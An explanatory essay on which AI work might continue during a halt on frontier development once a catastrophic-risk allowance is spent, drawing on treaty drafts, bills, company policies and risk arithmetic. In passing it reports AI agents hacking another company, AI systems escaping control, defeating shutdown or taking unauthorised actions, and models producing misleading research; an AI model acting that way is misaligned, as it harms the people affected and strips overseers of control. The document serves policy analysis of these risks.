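# Allowing only net-risk-reducing AI activity after a catastrophic risk allowance is exhausted

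## What is a catastrophic risk allowance, and what remains to be decided when it runs out?

A catastrophic risk allowance is a cap on the total probability of catastrophe that AI activity may add over a stated period. Someone with authority sets the cap in advance, and assessors estimate how much of it each year's activity uses up. When none is left, frontier AI development stops. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026, a few companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

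Writers disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list four kinds: humanity loses control of AI systems that pursue their own goals; malicious or careless people misuse AI, for instance to make biological weapons; great powers go to war over AI; or an authoritarian regime uses AI to entrench itself permanently. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts only an irreversible loss of human control. Even then, it is hard to say when the catastrophe has occurred. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project (August 2026), gives an early marker, the day a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and a late one, the death of more than a billion people. The longer list is more useful for an allowance, because much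 of the work people would want to continue after a stop concerns misuse.

### How an allowance runs out

Take a cap of 1% over ten years, and suppose that assessors settle on the following estimates.

| Year | Risk added (percentage points) | Total so far | Left under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

In this example, an allowance meant to last ten years runs out after three. The figures are fictional and only illustrate the arithmetic. Adding the yearly risks to get 1% slightly overstates the total, because a catastrophe can happen in year three only if none happened in years one and two. The exact total is 1 − (0.998 × 0.997 × 0.995), or 0.997%. The difference disappears in rounding here, but not when the risks are larger. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year but gives a probability of 1 −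 e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

Nobody can fill in such a table for the real world to a tenth of a point. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) takes the AI Futures Project's figure of 75% for the chance of catastrophe if companies race to superhuman AI at full speed, and treats it as the top of a range. It also runs its model at 25%, a forecasting group's figure for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. The two figures cover different periods, so they are not estimates of the same thing, but the gap between them is fifty times the whole cap in the table. Some assessors give no number that could be subtracted from a balance. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agrees with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were "low".

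When the allowance runs out, a halt begins, meaning a stop on frontier AI development. (Barnett and Scher use "halt" more broadly, for a global moratorium that also covers deployment.) Risk keeps accumulating during a halt, because stopping development removes only one of the two sources of danger that Gan distinguishes. Step hazard comes from advancing the frontier, that is, from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it stops while the halt lasts. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world at all, and it builds up for as long as the model runs.

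Suppose that half of year three's 0.5 points in the fictional ledger came from operating models that already existed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses the same half-and-half split in its baseline. At that rate of 0.25 points a year, the seven remaining years would add another 1.75 points, and the period would end at 2.75% even if no one built a new model.

An exemption allows a named activity to continue during a halt. The natural candidates are activities that would reduce the remaining risk. An activity is net risk-reducing if it leaves the total probability of catastrophe lower than if it had not taken place, though this is hard to calculate. The concern is that exemptions will also let capability work continue, meaning research or training that makes AI systems generally more capable.

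Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". An allowance supplies the trigger, but it leaves open what people may do after it runs out.

### What is running on the day of the halt

Gan divides a frontier developer's compute (its specialised chips, and the data centres and electricity they need) among three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. All three are under way when a halt is ordered, and stopping each one poses a different problem.

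Stopping all training runs could also stop work that reduces risk. In a training run, a developer adjusts a model on large quantities of data or, in reinforcement learning, rewards it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. The company continued smaller training runs because it needed them to check its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), most of the reinforcement learning on Astra, its strongest upcoming model, between 20 July and 6 August served to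 test safety and security improvements.

Tighter security rules for Astra followed on 7 August. Over the next week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models. A halt that covers one model may therefore shift work to other models.

Algorithm research, the search for ways to get more capability from the same compute, is harder to stop because much of it needs only people thinking and small experiments. The AI Futures Project's bluntest option would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group concedes that even then, staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might generate training data beforehand to use later.

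Developers earn their revenue by serving existing models, which is also the source of the state hazard. A halt on development alone would let them continue serving models, and they could use this to get around the halt. A company could train on the logs of its customers' conversations, or have an outside firm produce training data with the model and send it back. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree to do neither.

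If the models keep running, safety testing and monitoring presumably have to continue too, although both require running frontier AI. A literal ban on internal use of frontier models would stop the monitoring while the products kept running. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) that it monitors.

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on telling whether they do. OpenAI's rule in August was that safety and alignment work would move first into the newly secured research environments. In Gan's scenario, the final and most capable model is about 57 times as dangerous as his monthly limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. That takes a little over 17 months with all compute devoted to safety. Without safety research,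 the danger never falls to the limit, and the halt has no natural end. Gan acknowledges that the 17 months rest on a guess, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

Finally, outsiders may depend on the developer's models for defence. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, the company's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and the bottleneck became patching them rather than finding them. A halt that withdrew the model would interrupt defenders partway through the repairs. But the same skill can also help attackers find vulnerabilities. Similarly, a model with enough biological knowledge to help with a vaccine may have enough to help with a pathogen.

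### Why the problem is sharper in 2026

A few years ago, a developer could have roughly halted capability work by sending its capability team home and keeping its safety team at work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The company gives this as a reason to build one, but an automated safety researcher can also do capability research.

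Anthropic's figures show both uses. Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic also has a standing test that resembles capability work on a small scale, in which a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times the original speed.

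In April 2026 Anthropic also reported giving Claude-powered agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The agents followed much the same routine as in the speed test, proposing a change, running it, measuring its effect and trying again. The difference between the two projects is the goal that someone gave the agents, which can change from one task to the next.

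Mistakes in sorting such work also matter more than they used to. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, if the direction is right, an hour of mislabelled agent work adds more capability than an hour of a researcher's time once did.

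### What exists as of December 2026

No developer or government is known to use a risk allowance. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) urged developers to state a risk tolerance as a probability over time, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They found that no developer had explicitly done so.

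Companies instead have capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published company policies, of which nine contain such thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. Unlike an allowance, these thresholds do not track total risk. Each applies to one developer's model at a time, so five companies that each stop just short of a threshold still count as having used up nothing. One threshold concerns the pace of progress. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets it at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged in early November that the company had already crossed it. Days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the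 threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

OpenAI's summer pause is the closest any developer has come to a halt, and it had exemptions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and customer-facing products continued. OpenAI reviewed its suspended research workloads one by one and decided for itself which could safely resume.

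Proposals for a coordinated pause would not leave the decision to a single company. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is understood and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American courts might treat a formal agreement like this as an illegal restriction of output among competitors, though a statute ordering the pause would largely remove that problem. He also recalls the 2023 open letter that called on all labs to pause training for six months. No lab did so, although the letter drew tens of thousands of signatures.

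Staff at the companies returned to the subject on 28 July 2026 with a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 names and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The statement does not list the work that would continue during one.

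The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals in reply, and one of them is the closest available proposal to an allowance. It would require each company to keep the existential risk it creates below a limit, for example 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. This limits the rate of risk but not the total, so a company that stays just under the limit may continue indefinitely. The example limit is also very loose compared with the ledger above, since a single company would use up the ledger's ten-year cap in a month. Under the simpler option of an outright pause, the group would like to reserve some compute for safety research, but it leaves this out of the basic version because safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research.

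## What would halt proposals still permit, and why would some permit nothing?

Nobody has drafted exemptions for a halt that begins when a risk allowance runs out, but people who drafted halts with other triggers also had to decide what work could continue. The most detailed draft is the model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). All four writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers extinction the likely result of building superintelligence with current methods. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades.

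### The draft treaty

Article IV limits training by the amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

| Computation used in training | What the draft allows |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may train without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Training with advance reporting, approved techniques and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
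| Above 10^24 FLOP | Nothing, unless a carve-out applies |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Nothing |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is low compared with what some existing models have used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about three times as much, and Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above the limit in mid-2025.

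The article's fourth paragraph allows a technical body set up by the treaty to authorise carve-outs for medical technology, self-driving cars, model safety tests, and anything else the body's Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that the body will approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

The treaty's Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each can veto any exception by overruling the technical body. Either government could therefore block a medical project or a safety evaluation for reasons unrelated to safety. Where inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General may also change the training limits or the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for thirty days. The obvious use of this power is to tighten the rules, but the wording would also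 allow loosening them in an emergency in which defenders needed a restricted method.

Even with approval to train, developers may use only techniques on a list that the technical body maintains for runs above 10^22 FLOP. This is a list test, an exemption rule that permits only activities or techniques named in advance. It simplifies inspection but suits alignment research badly, because a new way of training a model to be honest would not yet be on the list. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors treat a novel method in a medium-sized run as evidence that someone had done restricted research. A researcher would have to develop the method in runs below 10^22 FLOP, then ask the technical body to add it to the list before trying it in larger runs.

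Limits on computation would also weaken over time if research continued. The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years an unsupervised run of 10^22 FLOP would produce what now takes 10^24. Article VIII therefore restricts research as well as training. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would greatly raise capability or cut the computation required;
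- ways to spread training across sites outside the monitored facilities, or to evade the limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A research division within the technical body would then classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research may continue as long as governments monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Nobody may carry out prohibited research, and governments may not support it by funding, teaching, hosting or publishing it. The draft leaves the classifications to the division, which can revise them, and researchers may ask it to classify or reclassify an activity.

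Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Neither the carve-outs in Article IV nor the permitted and restricted categories in Article VIII mention alignment research by name. Some of it would count as safety evaluation, and some would be unrestricted because it neither brings superintelligence closer nor makes the treaty harder to verify. But alignment research that improves how developers train general-purpose models could fall into the first restricted category, and the division would have to decide case by case.

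The treaty protects alignment research less explicitly than it protects self-driving cars. This is awkward, because Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the halt might be an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems.

A developer could not justify a forbidden run by explaining its purpose, because Article II treats anyone who exceeds the limits without explicit authorisation as trying to build superintelligence. This rules out a purpose test, meaning an exemption based on what an activity is for. Under Article VIII, officials instead classify research by how much it would advance general capability. No clause provides an effects test, based on whether an activity lowers total risk. An alignment method that made models much safer and considerably more capable would therefore get credit for the safety only at the officials' discretion.

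The draft's most valuable permission, which needs no carve-out, lets companies keep running the models they have. The draft's definition of frontier training methods also excludes techniques, such as prompting, that do not change a model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training). Researchers could therefore keep testing how existing models behave, examine their internal workings, and use them as research assistants. They could also train an existing model further, up to 10^23 FLOP. The carve-out clause mentions only the 10^24 limit, so it is unclear whether a safety project could exceed this lower cap.

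The drafters allowed models to keep running because it was not obvious that the models existing in August 2025 could bring superintelligence much closer just by running. They added that if a model could automate much of AI development, running it would need to be controlled as well as training. METR's estimate that AI help explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests that such models already exist or soon will. A treaty drafted on the same principles in December 2026 would probably have to restrict running the models that automated alignment research depends on.

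### The American and British bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

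The bill's reach depends on its definitions, which are wider than the treaty's. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The bill also covers systems that are not superintelligent. According to Reason's critical opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

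Both traits matter for exemptions because they also make a model useful for safety work. A model that can run alignment experiments on its own would probably have the banned research trait, whatever its owner used it for. A model that finds software vulnerabilities for defenders, as Mythos Preview did in Project Glasswing, would risk having the hacking trait. Because the ban covers possession and internal use, a company could not keep such a model even if it used it only for safety research. Reason points out that the sponsors described current models as able to automate research and hack computers, which implies that the ban would cover systems already in use. Reckless and intentional violations would both be crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so a laboratory would want a written exemption before working with such a model.

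The sponsors' summary contains no exemption for safety research, but it has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to defeat shutdown commands. Someone would have to hold the model, modify it and test the result, so the summary implies that at least one kind of safety work on dangerous models would continue under government supervision. This is much narrower than alignment research in general, because it includes repairing existing systems but not studying how to build safer ones.

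The British bill of September 2026 also targets superintelligent AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a supporter who presents the ban as a matter of national security, and reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. A ban on superintelligence alone would interrupt little current safety work, so it would need few exemptions. A bill would need more if it defined superintelligence broadly or banned its precursors, as the American one does.

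### Company policies

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 policy on dangerous capabilities, exempted safety work from a halt on development. The policy graded models on several kinds of risk, with "critical" as the highest grade. If a model would remain at critical even after safeguards, OpenAI would not develop it further, though this should not rule out development that enhances safety. The company would turn its efforts to solving the safety problem, and could resume work to enhance capabilities only when it could reasonably assure itself that the work was safe.

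This is close to a purpose test, but a loose one, because the framework did not define safety-enhancing development or limit how much capability such work could add, and OpenAI itself would decide what qualified. The revised framework of April 2025 requires OpenAI to halt further development at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and does not distinguish between kinds of development. In practice, OpenAI did distinguish between them in the summer of 2026, when it paused some training but continued smaller runs to check its safeguards.

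Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with a weaker one, to delay development if it both led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Such a policy has little need for a safety research exemption. While a competitor is level or ahead, Anthropic doesn't have to stop, so safety research and capability work can both continue.

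### Why some would permit nothing

By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in a March 2023 TIME article for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions, even for governments or militaries. He added that if he could write the law freely, he might exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, provided it was not trained on internet text or to the level where it began to talk or plan. He would drop this exemption if it complicated the issue at all.

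Yudkowsky's reason for giving up the biology system was that an exemption could damage the rule. He did not say the system itself would be dangerous. An official can check fairly easily whether a large training run is taking place, but deciding whether it is solely for biology means arguing about data and intentions, and every government with a project it wanted exempted would join that argument. An exemption that is harmless in itself can therefore still raise total risk if negotiating it delays the halt or sets a precedent for others. How much it would raise the risk is a political guess, and MIRI's own staff now seem to judge it differently from Yudkowsky, since the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted there allows for exemptions.

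A deeper reason to refuse an exemption for alignment research is the belief that the research would fail. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that even the most gifted people now alive are not capable enough to solve the problem. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. If they are right, an exemption for alignment research buys very little, while the research might still stumble on something that makes AI more capable. (Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported some work on understanding the internals of AI systems, so his opposition is not total.)

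Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, replied to this plan in a 2026 essay. Most methods of enhancing human intelligence act on biological brains, so he expects them to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to make the method work, then create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research at the speed of human thought. He adds that enhanced people might seek power for themselves, much as a misaligned AI might.

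Copying a human brain into a computer could avoid the delays of biological enhancement, but Carlsmith thinks the technology is still far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Developing it quickly would take a lot of AI labour, and running the copies would take a lot of computing power, so a halt designed around this plan would have to exempt both. The enhanced researchers might also eventually have to study real AI systems, and regulators would then have to make the decision they had postponed about whether to allow such research.

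Scher and colleagues are also sceptical of automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and building stronger ones to help adds to the danger. People would also need either trustworthy systems or ways of getting useful work out of untrustworthy ones, and Scher and colleagues call it "an irresponsible gamble" to count on either. Anthropic's experiment in April 2026, in which agents outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem, weakens the claim that AI systems cannot do such research at all. It is much weaker evidence about problems for which nobody can write a scoring rule.

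They have similar doubts about defence. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may favour attackers so heavily that no affordable defence works. Even where defenders eventually win, as they may in cybersecurity, attackers could have the advantage until everyone has repaired their systems.

These arguments count against relying on automated research or defence instead of a long halt, but they are weaker against permitting either during one. During a halt, nobody needs to build a stronger model to help with the research, and defence only has to leave the world somewhat safer than it would otherwise be, rather than make continued development safe. Trusting AI to do research would still be a problem, because existing models may produce misleading work or take unauthorised actions.

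### What a halt costs without exemptions

Carlsmith argues that a halt should buy time for making AI safe. He considers alignment research on real systems the most important thing for a halt to allow. He includes automated research because human researchers are few and slow, and he doubts that a halt can last for decades, partly because algorithms improve. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer stood still, a rogue developer with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress, though AI systems doing research in secret could speed it up. If a halt is short and its rules forbid alignment research, the danger could be as high when it ends as when it began.

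An exemption for automated research would also have to give researchers more than legal permission. They would need models good enough for the work, which may or may not have to be frontier models, and enough computing power to run them in large numbers.

Waiting also leaves people and civilisations exposed to other dangers. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. For individuals he uses the death rate, about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, or 0.75%. He then assumes that safe superintelligence would remove both risks entirely, which favours haste. Even so, he finds that another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

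The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *m* be the probability of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, *n* the probability if they wait a year, and *b* the probability that something else goes fatally wrong during that year. Going ahead gives a 1 − *m* chance of a good outcome. Waiting gives (1 − *b*)(1 − *n*). Waiting is therefore better when

*m* − *n* > *b*(1 − *n*).

If the AI risk is around 20%, it has to fall during the year by about 0.08 percentage points with *b* at 0.1%, or by about 0.6 points with *b* at 0.75%. These figures are slightly below Carlsmith's rounded ones, because surviving the year is worth less if AI may then cause a catastrophe anyway.

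The case for waiting depends much more on how fast the AI risk falls than on its level. A 20% risk that stays at 20% gives no reason to wait. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, is more impatient because he counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and so uses an annual death risk of 2.5%. In the example above, the AI risk would then have to fall by about 2 points a year to justify waiting. Bostrom generally favours a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith thinks this death risk is too high, though he has not fully worked out why the two estimates differ. He also gives great weight to future generations, which makes the 0.1% figure more important.

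Exemptions affect both sides of the inequality, since alignment research makes the AI risk fall faster and defensive work on pandemics or cyberattacks lowers the risk of waiting. Carlsmith says that reducing background risk with less powerful AI tools would strengthen the case for delay. But if AI models already in circulation make biological attacks easier and defences do not keep up, every year of the halt becomes more dangerous.

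As a fictional example, suppose again that the AI risk is 20%, so going ahead now gives an 80% chance of a good outcome. The risk of waiting a year is 0.35 points, with 0.1 from Carlsmith and 0.25 from AI models that are already running, as in the fictional ledger for the risk allowance. Suppose also that exempt alignment research makes AI risk fall by 2 points a year instead of 0.2, and exempt defensive work cuts the risk of waiting by 0.2 points.

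| Work permitted during the halt | Yearly fall in AI risk (points) | Risk of waiting a year (points) | Chance of a good outcome after waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.35 | 79.9% |
| Defensive work only | 0.2 | 0.15 | 80.1% |
| Alignment research only | 2 | 0.35 | 81.7% |
| Both | 2 | 0.15 | 81.9% |

Waiting is slightly worse than going ahead if nothing is exempt, and slightly better if only defensive work is. Alignment research contributes the most, but only because the example assumes that it works well. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view would put its contribution near zero, and defensive work would then supply nearly all the benefit of the exemptions. The table also leaves out capability spillover, the contribution that safety or defensive work makes to more capable AI. If exempt research helped a secret project build superintelligence sooner, that danger would add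 to the table's figure for the risk of waiting, and a large enough increase would cancel the gain.

Carlsmith thinks it can be a mistake to keep a halt in place until there is something like a formal proof of safety or a very broad consensus, as some supporters would. Waiting for the last small reductions in AI risk may add more danger from other sources than it removes. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, list an established consensus on alignment methods among the possible conditions for lifting the halt in their treaty. The disagreement is partly about numbers. The inequality favours a very long wait if misaligned AI is nearly certain to kill everyone and the risk falls slowly but steadily, and Scher and colleagues start much closer to that belief than Carlsmith does.

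Carlsmith also accepts that exemptions are harder to run between rival countries than within one. A domestic regulator can examine a company's safety case, the evidence that its next step is safe, without showing it to competitors. An international body would employ people from rival states, and each government would expect its secrets to leak. Under the treaty, a developer must give the technical body access to all its training code and data before a supervised run, and the body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China. Leaked methods could help secret projects and so shorten the halt. Carlsmith thinks countries could manage sharing safety research more easily than approvals for new development, but safety research can also give away secrets.

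For these reasons, Carlsmith concedes that anything beyond a plain worldwide stop may be too complicated, at least at first, and that a plain stop could still be worth having if further progress is dangerous enough. With the fictional figures, a year without exemptions lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80% to about 79.9%, and twenty such years at the same rates lower it to about 78.3%. A government could therefore stop everything while it worked out which exemptions it could supervise, and lose little if it did so quickly. The treaty would begin in much the same way, because no carve-out for large training runs exists until the technical body authorises it.

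## What would make an activity net risk-reducing?

Officials who permit any work during a halt need a rule for deciding which projects qualify. The proposals so far contain two such rules. OpenAI's first framework came close to a purpose test, and the draft treaty uses a list test, naming the training methods it approves. Officials could also use an effects test or a capability-neutrality test, which permits work only if it produces no measurable gain in general capability.

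| Test | Permits | Wrongly permits | Wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Work that someone does for safety or defence | Capability work under a safety label | Work that lowers risk but has a commercial aim |
| Effects | Work that lowers estimated total risk | Harmful work with an optimistic forecast | Useful work whose benefits nobody can estimate |
| List | Activities or techniques named in advance | A listed technique that has become dangerous as models improved | A useful technique too new for the list |
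| Capability-neutrality | Work with no measurable gain in general capability | Work that is dangerous in some other way | A method that makes models much safer and slightly more capable |

The purpose test is the easiest to pass dishonestly. When AI agents do the work, the only visible difference between alignment and capability research may be the stated goal, which the applicant writes. An honest company can also fail the test. A software firm that uses a frontier model to repair its products may only want fewer customer complaints, but the repairs still lower risk.

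Officials designing a capability-neutrality test could start from a checklist in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which researchers can fill in for their own papers. One item is whether the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, including reasoning, planning and efficiency, but also helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. A "yes" counts against the work, though not decisively. Since alignment research tries to make models do what users intend, a strict version of this test would exclude some of the alignment research it should protect. The checklist's rationale is that machine learning has progressed so fast that safety researchers already have plenty to study without advancing capabilities themselves.

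The answers to a checklist like this also depend on who fills it in. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a copy completed for the paper itself, which states that the work might hasten general capabilities only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might help people think about integrating technology. That is believable for a conceptual paper. A company would have a commercial reason to give a similar answer about a large experiment, so during a halt someone else would have to measure the model's general abilities before and after the work. Those measurements would still miss a technique that barely improves today's models but greatly improves larger ones.

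Lists are the simplest to inspect, but someone first has to decide what goes on them. The effects test is the hardest to apply and the only one that deals directly with total risk, which the allowance limits.

### Differential technological development

The effects test resembles "differential technological development", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. He thought bans on commercially attractive technologies would usually fail to stop their development completely. He therefore proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others.

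*Differential Technology Development* distinguishes three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as code locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but reduce the harm it does. Substitutes provide the same benefit at less risk, as clean energy does for fossil fuels. In a halt, alignment research would produce safety technologies, and repairing software before attackers exploit it would be defensive. A drug-discovery system without general abilities would be a substitute for a frontier model.

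Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, write that anyone applying this idea must be able to anticipate a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. They judge that both are sometimes possible. A regulator running a halt already controls the timing, at least of declared work, so the difficulty is anticipating the effects.

Sandberg thinks this is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvements come in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. But even specialists can miss an obvious use. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no reason to suppress Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar. American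 engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

Sandberg expects the approach to work best when the safety technology acts directly on the danger, and worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many and hard to predict. Frontier AI is a general-purpose technology, so a project that uses a frontier model for one narrow job should be easier to assess than one that changes how people build frontier models.

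Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that the category is defined well enough to be useful. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology, whereas Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty to stop anyone from building it. Nielsen has found that well-informed people often think it obvious whether a technology is offensive or defensive, yet disagree about which it is. He recommends regular re-evaluation by independent people with different backgrounds. In a halt, this would mean giving each exemption an expiry date so that officials have to review it.

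### Calculating the net change

The effects test comes down to a sum:

net change in risk = direct risk added + capability spillover − risk reduction

The direct risk is the chance that the work itself causes a catastrophe, for instance because a model escapes or someone steals it while researchers have unusual access to it. Capability spillover is the chance that the work makes AI more capable, multiplied by the risk this would add. The reduction is the chance that the work succeeds and people use the results, multiplied by the risk this would remove.

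All three terms are in percentage points of the probability of catastrophe, because relative changes can mislead. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, making heart attacks 5% deadlier would kill far more people than making shark attacks 5% deadlier.

Suppose a laboratory applies to use a frontier model it already has for a year of interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models. The figures below are fictional.

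| | Central estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct risk added | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Capability spillover | 0.5 × 0.030 = 0.015 | 0.8 × 0.050 = 0.040 |
| Risk reduction | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
| Net change | −0.015 | +0.050 |

The central estimate gives a 50% chance that the findings help someone build more capable AI, which would add 0.030 points of risk, and a 40% chance that the researchers develop a method that removes 0.10 points. The project passes on this estimate but fails on the pessimistic one. Existing models in the fictional ledger add 1.75 points over the seven remaining years of the halt, so a successful project would remove about 6% of that.

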